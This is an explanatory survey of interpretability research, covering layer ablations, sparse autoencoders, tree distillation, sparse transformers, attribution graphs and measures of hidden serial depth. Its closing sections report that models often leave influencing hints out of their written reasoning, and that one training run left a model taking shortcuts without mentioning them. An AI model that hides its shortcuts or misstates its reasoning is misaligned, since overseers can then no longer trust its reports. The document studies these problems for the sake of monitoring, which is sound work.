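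Modern language models also use a running total. In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun, Pickett and colleagues skipped, reversed and shuffled the middle layers of trained language models. They also ran the middle layers side by side on the same input and averaged the results. Performance declined gradually in most of these tests. Order mattered more for mathematics and reasoning than for tasks that depend mainly on the meaning of words. Removing the first or last few layers hurt performance much more than removing middle ones.

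These models therefore need less sequential processing than their design suggests. The middle layers are still not interchangeable, since replacing them all with copies of a single middle layer harmed performance more than any other change tested. Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent information in a common way but perform different operations on it. Their experiments do not identify those operations, so a layer that can be removed with little harm may be no easier to understand than the others.

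### Layers that compensate

A small loss of accuracy after an ablation may also mean that other layers have changed what they contribute. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how a language model recalls facts. When they removed an attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. Some late non-attention layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. The model's weights did not change, but the later layers produced different outputs because they received different inputs.

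For example, suppose an early layer adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer and the later layers add 2, for a total of 5. If researchers remove the early layer and the later layers then add 4, the total falls only to 4. The ablation makes the early layer appear to add 1 point instead of 3.

McGrath and colleagues found this kind of *self-repair* even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might be expected to produce it because it randomly switches off parts of a model during training. They also found that removing a layer usually affected only a small number of later layers. The layers were therefore loosely coupled, as in a nearly decomposable system, but the remaining connections were enough to distort a measurement made on one layer alone.

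### Searching for better parts

By 2025, many researchers had stopped treating single units and layers as the natural parts of a network. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks do not naturally divide along architectural lines. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the obvious structural parts often do not match meaningful functions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any single number that is calculated from a network's inputs and can have its own meaning, including combinations of neurons.

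A *sparse autoencoder* searches for such combinations automatically. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input, and then to reconstruct the original output from that list:

f = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here h is the layer's output, f is the list of features and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training reduces

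‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and a larger λ makes more of them zero.

The method is a response to superposition. In the earlier example, a single unit stores two concepts as h = x₁ − x₂. An autoencoder can separate them with the features f₁ = max(0, h) and f₂ = max(0, −h), and reconstruct the unit as f₁ − f₂. The features are correct if only one concept is present. If both are present, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, h is 0.2 and the features are 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the second concept is missing from the features. An accurate reconstruction therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found the right features.

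Researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to large language models in 2023, and Google released a large public collection of them for its Gemma 2 models in August 2024. Two papers from 2025 raised doubts about the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features from a large autoencoder often split into simpler ones. For instance, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one large case, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

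Training sparse autoencoders on more data brings little improvement on some measures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes results for autoencoders with about 64,000 features, trained on a small Gemma 2 model. With 100 times as much data, the score for automatic descriptions of the features rose only from 0.703 to 0.712. The accuracy of single-feature probes rose more, from 0.756 to 0.805. According to the paper, autoencoders can also behave similarly without learning the same features.

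Sparse autoencoders remain in wide use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists attempts to use them to filter training data, improve search and remove knowledge from language models. A feature can be useful for such tasks without being one of the network's natural parts, much as a probe can find information that the network ignores. Researchers also disagree about how to judge the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the tests using random baselines for comparison, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the standard benchmarks.

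Even if the features are reliable, a person may have too many labels to read. In the Gemma results, the autoencoder trained on the most data had an average of about 1,290 features active at a time, which is only 2% of its features. To account for the model's state at one layer, for one word or part of a word, a person would have to read the label of every active feature.

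## Can a neural network be made easier to read by making it sequential or sparse?

Probes and sparse autoencoders examine a network as it is, but researchers have also tried replacing the network with a more readable model or training it differently from the start. These designs can test Sokol and Vogt's claim. If sequential processing makes models easier to understand, adding it to a network should help. But if networks are hard to understand because so many parts affect one another, cutting connections should help even when the processing stays concurrent.

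### Copying a network into a tree

An exact conversion of a network usually produces a tree that is too large to read, but an approximate copy can be small. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, a program that makes such copies. It never looks at the network's weights, only at its predictions:

1. Run the training cases through the network and replace the true outcomes with the network's predictions.
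2. Find the leaf where another test could most improve the match with the network.
3. If fewer than 1,000 cases reach that leaf, generate artificial cases that fit the answers on the path, and run those through the network too.
4. Add the test that best separates the network's predictions.
5. Repeat until nearly all the cases at each leaf have the same prediction, or the tree has 15 tests.

For step 2, TREPAN gives each leaf n the score

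f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and *fidelity* is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf with 40% of the cases and 90% fidelity scores 0.04. One with only 10% of the cases but 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first.

| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
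|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The copies were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, and averaged 9 to 12 tests. But one TREPAN test can cover several features, such as "at least two of: no past default, stable income, no debt". Such a test counts the conditions that are met and compares the total with a cut-off, so each step of the sequence is a small piece of concurrent processing. The trees for protein-coding DNA averaged 10 tests but 36 conditions. Craven and Shavlik used tree size as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers.

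A fidelity of 85.7% means the tree's prediction differs from the network's in one case out of seven. Even when the predictions match, the tree and the network may reach them by different calculations, as the loan tree and the loan score do with their decisions.

In a survey of models that combine networks and trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) judge that ordinary trees are too limited to do the same job for modern deep networks. Some newer methods use the network's internals as well as its outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents one that provably runs in polynomial time. In *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) turn the activity in each layer into branches of a tree.

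### Testing a copied tree on readers

CoExplain, the system in *Editable XAI*, also trains a tree on a network's predictions and chooses the depth that gives the best match. On three tasks with four or five features each, the trees' predictions matched the networks' 96.5% to 97.5% of the time.

The researchers then tested the system on 43 people from a university. For each case, participants predicted the network's output without the tree and then again with the tree in view. Fifteen of them could read the tree but not change it:

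| Task | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| House prices | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 74.4% |

Anyone who followed the tree exactly would have been right about 97% of the time, so the tree's high fidelity did not ensure that people could use it to predict the network. One likely reason is that the researchers had taught participants guideline rules designed to conflict with what the network had learned. People may have followed their own expectations instead of the path through the tree. One participant objected that extra bedrooms should not lead to a low price.

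The other participants could rewrite the tree, and CoExplain built a network from their rules. With the tree in view, they predicted its output correctly 87% to 94% of the time. This result is weaker than it looks because they had partly designed the model they were predicting. Editing also reduced accuracy on the original data, from 78.9% for the unedited networks to 69.9% when people edited the rules with automatic suggestions and 59.8% when they edited without them.

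### Turning a tree into a network

CoExplain can build a network from a tree because the two have matching parts. Li and colleagues trace the idea to the "entropy net" of the early 1990s, which has one layer for the tests, one for the paths and one for the predictions. CoExplain represents "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, and combines conditions with

p and q = max(0, p + q − 1)

p or q = min(1, p + q)

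For the loan applicant with no past default, no stable income and no debt, "no default" and "no stable income" are both 1, so the unit that combines them gives max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. Combining this with "no debt" gives 1 again, so the applicant fits one path to approval. The unit for the other path, no default with a stable income, gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The output is min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, so the bank approves the loan.

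Each unit in this network stands for a test, part of a path or a decision, and anyone who knows which can read the network as easily as the tree. CoExplain can improve a user's rules by training the network further. Adjusting only the thresholds preserves the structure of the tree, but adjusting every weight may change what the units stand for. To explain the retrained network, CoExplain copies it into a new tree.

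### Building the tree into the network

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, thought it wise to give up on understanding hidden units one by one. Their alternative is a tree that a computer can train in the same way as a network. In a *soft decision tree*, each test gives a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p = σ(β(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

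Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, the weights w and the constant b are specific to that test, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the curve used in logistic regression. A larger β moves the probability of going right closer to 0 or 1. With β = 1, a total of 2 gives an 88% chance of going right. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and each leaf has a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers.

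On images of handwritten digits, a soft tree with eight tests per path was 94.45% accurate. Training it both to match the true labels and to imitate a neural network raised this to 96.76%. The network reached 99.21%, so the better tree still made about four times as many errors. On a dataset of letters described by numerical measurements, a tree trained to imitate a group of networks reached 81.0%, while the group reached 95.9%.

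The order of the tests makes some of them easier to read. Near the bottom of a smaller tree, the earlier tests have left only 3 and 8 as likely answers. This context makes sense of a picture of the next test's weights, which shows two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. But every test uses all 784 pixels of the image, so a path of eight tests contains 6,272 weights. A person can take in the weights for an image as a picture, but not the weights for a list of unrelated measurements. Frosst and Hinton do not report a study with human readers.

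A *neural-backed decision tree* keeps most of an ordinary image network but replaces its final step with a tree. The tree might first separate animals from vehicles, then birds from other animals. Its tests use the network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. Li and colleagues describe this kind of design as a compromise, because trees with neural tests tend to lose accuracy and designers give them a network's internal representation as input to recover some of it.

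The compromise limits what the path can explain. A path such as "animal, then bird, then owl" shows how the model narrowed down the answer and, after a mistake, which step went wrong. But the path would look the same if the network had recognised the animal by the forest behind it.

The problem is worse when the tests have no names, because a reader can see the order of the tests but not what they check. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, examined a tree for bird photographs in which a network had learned every test. When they compared the photographs that went left at the root with those that went right, they could not tell what the root test was.

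### Asking one readable question at a time

Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore have people write the questions first. Their method, *Information Pursuit*, then chooses which to ask about each case:

q₁ = the question q with the largest I(q(X); Y)

qₖ₊₁ = the question q with the largest I(q(X); Y | the first k answers)

X is the case, Y is the label to predict, and I is *mutual information*, the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the label. Uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

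H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible labels. The method stops when one label is probable enough, for example 99%, or when no remaining question would provide much information.

Suppose the eight possible loan applicants are equally common. The bank approves three of them, so the uncertainty about the decision is 0.95 bits. If the applicant has a past default, the uncertainty drops to zero. If not, the bank approves three out of four, which leaves 0.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.41 bits, so asking about past default provides about 0.55 bits. Asking about income or debt first would provide only 0.05. Information Pursuit therefore starts with past default, like the loan tree, and stops there if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, income and debt each provide 0.31 bits, so it can ask about either next.

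An ordinary tree-learning algorithm estimates these quantities by counting past cases, but each question leaves fewer cases to count. If every answer halves the group, 60,000 cases shrink to about one after 16 questions. Information Pursuit instead estimates the quantities with a *generative model*, a neural network trained to model how the answers and labels vary together. It also computes only the branch that applies to the current case, so it can use far more questions than a stored tree could hold.

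In one run, the input was a handwritten 6, and each question revealed a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. The first patch, near the centre, contained part of a vertical stroke, and the method's top prediction was 1. The next, slightly lower, revealed a horizontal stroke and left 2, 3, 6 and 8 as the likely answers. After four patches, the method assigned 6 a probability of over 90%.

In another run, the questions were about the features of a bird. After five answers, including that the bird had a yellow belly but no yellow throat, four of the 200 species remained likely. The answer to a question about the breast ruled out two of them, and the answer to one about the back ruled out a third. After nine questions, the method gave a 99% probability that the bird was a great crested flycatcher.

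| Task | Average questions | Information Pursuit | Ordinary tree | Network given every answer | Best unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2 | 96.8% | 90.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Japanese characters | 12.9 | 91.0% | 78.0% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| Clothing | 14.5 | 85.6% | 80.8% | 88.4% | 96.7% |
| Bird species | 14.7 | 76.7% | 68.8% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| News topics | 199.3 | 71.2% | 63.0% | 71.5% | 86.5% |

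For the three image tasks in the top rows, the question counts come from stopping at 99% confidence, while the accuracy figures come from thresholds chosen separately for each dataset.

The method loses accuracy in two ways. Asking only a few questions lowered accuracy by at most about four percentage points, judging by the gap between Information Pursuit and the network given every answer. Using only questions that people can read lowered it by up to 15 points, judging by the gap between that network and the best unrestricted one. The largest loss was on news topics, where each question asks whether a headline and its summary contain a certain word, so the answers leave out word order.

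The resulting explanations can be long. Nearly 200 questions about single words, most of them answered "no", are far more than anyone can keep in mind, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues show only the 20 most informative ones in their example. Some steps are also not open to inspection, because a neural network answers the questions about birds and the generative model that chooses the next question is also a network. The advantage over a neural-backed tree is that "does it have a yellow belly?" has a fixed meaning, so a person can check the answer against the photograph. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared explanations by length and predictive accuracy, but did not report whether people understood them better.

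### Keeping connections short

Cutting connections can make the parts of a network more independent without adding a sequence of questions. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, do this with a method called *brain-inspired modular training*. They give every unit a position in space and penalise long connections:

total penalty = λ Σ d|w|

where w is the weight of a connection, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the program also swaps units within a layer when this shortens the connections.

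When a task consisted of two unrelated formulas with different inputs, the network split into two separate parts, and the split was visible in a diagram of the connections. Performance fell only slightly on simple tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, although errors on some of the formulas increased several-fold from a very low level.

Separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions, however. Liu and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers on a "clock" with 59 positions. The network developed three separate modules and was 100% accurate. Removing any one module reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%, because the modules worked by a kind of vote. None of them produces reliable answers without the others, so a reader who saw only a diagram of the connections could wrongly conclude that each module can be studied alone.

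### Training with mostly zero weights

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind modern language models, to continue Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few neurons in the next layer (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*).

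To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of the model, which they call a *circuit*, that could do each one. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value, so that only the circuit could respond to the input. On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance.

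One circuit, which needs nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the same brackets give a weaker signal in longer text. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs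 is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size is.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think the method is unlikely ever to produce a leading model. At a fixed total size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

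A small circuit can also misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same kind of search found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate, while the matching task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. In another task, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when two names had the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits almost always chose the wrong one.

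The replication set the removed units to zero instead of their average values, which may have made its circuits less faithful. Its results cast doubt on how researchers extract circuits, but do not show whether sparse training makes the model itself easier to understand.

### Later sparse models

Two later studies avoid some of this doubt by examining single parts instead of extracted circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as near verbs of speech, and the researchers tested it on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Most nonzero weights in the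 sparse models therefore still lack a simple description, and even a reliable rule does not explain what the weight does.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit activity instead of connections. In each layer of their small model, which writes children's stories, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons pass on a result. A language model described each neuron in a sample and used the description to predict when the neuron would respond. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same performance and 50% for guessing. In most of the examples they examined, a dozen or so neurons were enough to reproduce the small model's prediction.

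Like a decision tree, this model uses only a small part of itself for each prediction. But it must calculate all 8,192 values to find the top eight, and a strong response from one neuron can push another out of that group. A reader can ignore the inactive neurons when following a prediction, but would have to consider them to explain why they were inactive.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaces the weight tables of an existing model with sparse factors, with the aim of avoiding training a new one. As of November 2026, researchers still struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

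### Gains, costs and tests with people

| Design | What becomes easier to read | Main cost | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | A short tree | Disagrees with the network in 4–14% of cases | None |
| CoExplain | A short tree that users can edit | Editing lowers accuracy on the original data | 43 participants |
| Soft decision tree | The order of decisions, and some tests on images | About four times the network's errors on digits | None reported |
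| Information Pursuit | Each question and answer | Up to 15 points of accuracy, mostly from the choice of questions | None reported |
| Modular training | The layout of the connections | Small on simple tasks | None reported |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Small circuits | 100–1,000 times the computation | Researchers interpreted three circuits |
| Transformer with few active neurons | Single neurons | A much wider layer | Researchers inspected 20 neurons |

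Adding a sequence helped little when each step still combined hundreds of inputs, as in the soft tree, or when nobody could tell what a step tested. Sparse transformers became easier to analyse without adding a sequence of decisions, which fits the view that dependence between parts matters more than timing. But the evidence that they are easier to analyse comes from circuit sizes, automatic scores and the researchers who built them. Only the CoExplain study measured whether other people could better predict a network's output, and for house prices, reading the tree made almost no difference to their predictions.

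## Do language models work in steps that people can follow?

A language model mixes concurrent and sequential processing. It predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one, from all the text so far. Within each layer, a computer can process all the tokens of a prompt at the same time. The layers run one after another, and every new token goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. The model then adds the new token to the text and predicts the next one from the longer text, so each token it writes can change what it writes later.

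People can look for steps in a language model's layers and in the text it writes. The text is easier to read because many models write a *chain of thought*, an account of their reasoning, before they answer. But people can check whether that account is accurate only by examining the layers.

### Tracing the steps before a word

At the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happens inside a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, before it writes a word. Their tool is the *attribution graph*, a diagram of how internal features affected one another on a single prompt. They make one in four steps:

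1. Train a *replacement model* to imitate the layers that process each word separately. It has 30 million features, few of which are active at once, and many of them match concepts that people can name. The features of a sparse autoencoder only rewrite a layer's output, but these stand in for the layer's calculation.
2. Run the prompt through both models. Add *error nodes* for the differences between them, and keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on each earlier one.
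3. Calculate how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the output. Draw the features as nodes and the effects as arrows, then delete the parts that made little difference.
4. Group features with similar meanings and roles by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate the same features in Claude itself and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

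### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Claude might have done the same, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, although the prompt does not mention Texas. The Texas features then combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". In the shorter one, the Dallas features favoured "Austin" directly.

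When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Claude then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The best evidence for the intermediate step comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The Texas step therefore affects the answer, and a person can follow it.

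This is sequential in two of the three senses that apply to a decision tree. The steps happen in order, and the second depends on the result of the first. Unlike a tree, though, the model doesn't skip anything, because every layer runs for every word. Claude also used the two-step route and the shortcut together, whereas a tree sends each case down exactly one path.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude's method of addition is harder to recognise. At school, people learn to add the last digits first and carry the 1, so the tens have to wait for the ones. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 instead had two routes that ran in parallel:

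- One route estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced "near 92".
- The other found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produced "ends in 5".

Neither result is enough alone, but together they determine the answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next closest is 85, which is 7 away. Choosing the closest number always gives the right sum if the estimate is off by less than 5, so the first route's estimate can be quite rough.

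When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1, but they found no sign of that method in the graph. They attribute this to Claude having learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. Its explanations imitate the ones in its training data, where people describe their own methods.

Some parts of the calculation have the same function in different contexts. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If the year before a journal's first volume ends in 9, the year of volume 36 ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

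The effect of such a feature still depends on what else is active. For the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed Claude towards writing "9". But other features, which indicated that the expression had another step, directed the 9 into the multiplication, and Claude wrote "27". A person can describe what the addition features calculate without mentioning the rest of the model, but can't describe their effect on the answer that way.

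### What the graphs leave out

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the gaps come from the method itself. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. People also simplify the graphs a lot to make the diagrams, choosing which features to group and what to call them.

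The tests also have limits. When the researchers change a feature, they hold all values up to a chosen layer fixed, so some measured effects match the graph automatically. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's final output.

Only the first of two medical prompts produced a clear graph. That prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and Claude suggested asking about vision problems. The graph ran from her pregnancy and symptoms to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and then to its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

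In the second, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the features for a blocked artery received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers could not tell whether Claude had compared the two conditions or simply associated chest pain with heart trouble.

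Researchers have since become less ambitious about complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks towards more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a concern that the written reasoning of more capable models will reveal less about them.

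Anthropic has also developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders taught the company's researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the new method, which uses two copies of the language model. One turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate recovery.

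This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, although they became more informative as it went on. A description also covers only the information present at one point in the model, not the steps that led to it. Another tool, the J++ lens, identifies concepts in the middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that it detected the intermediate results in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

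### Why long calculations may need written text

The fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before it writes a word. If a calculation needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there.

It can be hard to tell how many steps a calculation needs, because the way people usually do it may take more steps than necessary. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, each of which depends on the one before. But a computer can add the numbers in pairs, all at the same time, then pair up the sums and repeat, finishing in 10 rounds.

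Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore use *circuit depth*. They break a calculation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying max(0, z) to one number, and count the operations on the longest chain from input to output. The depth is the smallest such count among all circuits of reasonable size that perform the calculation. Without the size limit, a giant table of answers to every possible input would make almost any calculation look short.

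The network that checks loan paperwork for inconsistencies is a small example. Its output is

max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)

The longest chain has five operations, which add a and b, subtract 1, apply the maximum, multiply by −2 and add the result to the first term. But the output depends only on a + b, and a second operation can turn the sums 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 0, so the depth is at most two. Finding the true minimum for a large network is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds.

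Their measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the longest such chain that does not pass through anything a person can read. For the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is

4,370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations, because the model combines information from all the earlier words concurrently. The bound for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662. These are elementary operations, so a single step such as "Dallas is in Texas" may take hundreds of them.

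Writing text removes the limit on the total length of a model's chain of operations. If the largest model writes 1,000 tokens, it can complete a chain of up to about 11.7 million operations, but any stretch longer than 11,662 operations must pass through the written text.

Some problems seem to require long chains of steps. Shallow circuits can provably reproduce any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and writes no intermediate steps. The depth of these circuits is either constant or grows with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, such as planning a series of actions when their results are uncertain.

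These results concern what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show how long a particular problem must be before a particular model has to write out steps. A model may also have already learned the answer or a shorter method.

### What can pass between words without being written

Even an ordinary transformer can carry some information forward without writing it down. A layer can use what earlier layers calculated at any previous word, so information can move along the text and up through the layers. A result from a late layer can get back to the first layer only through a word the model writes.

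Lindsey and colleagues found an example of planning in a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word, but changing them at later words had no effect. A person reading the text as it appeared would have learned the plan only from the last word. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they studied.

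Other designs could let much longer calculations go unwritten. A *recurrent* network passes internal results from each word to the next, so the longest hidden chain grows in proportion to the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these growth rates:

transformer: L(log T + log D)

recurrent network: (L + T) log D

where L is the number of layers and D is the size of the list of numbers that represents each word. With 50 layers, 100,000 tokens and lists of 4,096 numbers, the first expression is about 1,430 and the second about 1.2 million. These figures leave out constant factors, but they show how much the design matters. Some researchers have also proposed models that feed their final internal state back to the first layer instead of choosing a word, which would remove the written step altogether.

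The size of the hidden chain can depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes by repeatedly revising a draft instead of adding one word at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares its depth with that of a corresponding ordinary model, whose bound is 21,235. DiffusionGemma's order of processing is the same whether or not people can interpret the drafts, but its bound is 608,016 if they cannot, about 29 times the ordinary model's, and 23,571 if they can, 11% above it.

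*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for what counts as readable. A word that a model writes qualifies if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if developers have not added new symbols without a human meaning or trained the model to use words as a code for its internal numbers. By this rule, the hidden depth of publicly available models has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

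The rule is useful because anyone who knows a model's design and training plan can apply it before training begins. But it does not measure whether people can read the text. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore the effects of later training, even if that training makes a model's reasoning illegible. A low depth therefore means that long calculations have to pass through words, but those words may not mean what they seem to.

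### Does the text mention what influenced the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that suggests a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, the reasoning mentions the hint in 25% to 39% of cases, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at 25%.

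These low figures come from tests in which the model has little need to write out its steps. Following a hint takes far fewer steps than solving the problem, so the model can do it entirely within its layers. It may still have to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation, and tests with hints do not measure how often it leaves those out.

Training can make the omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

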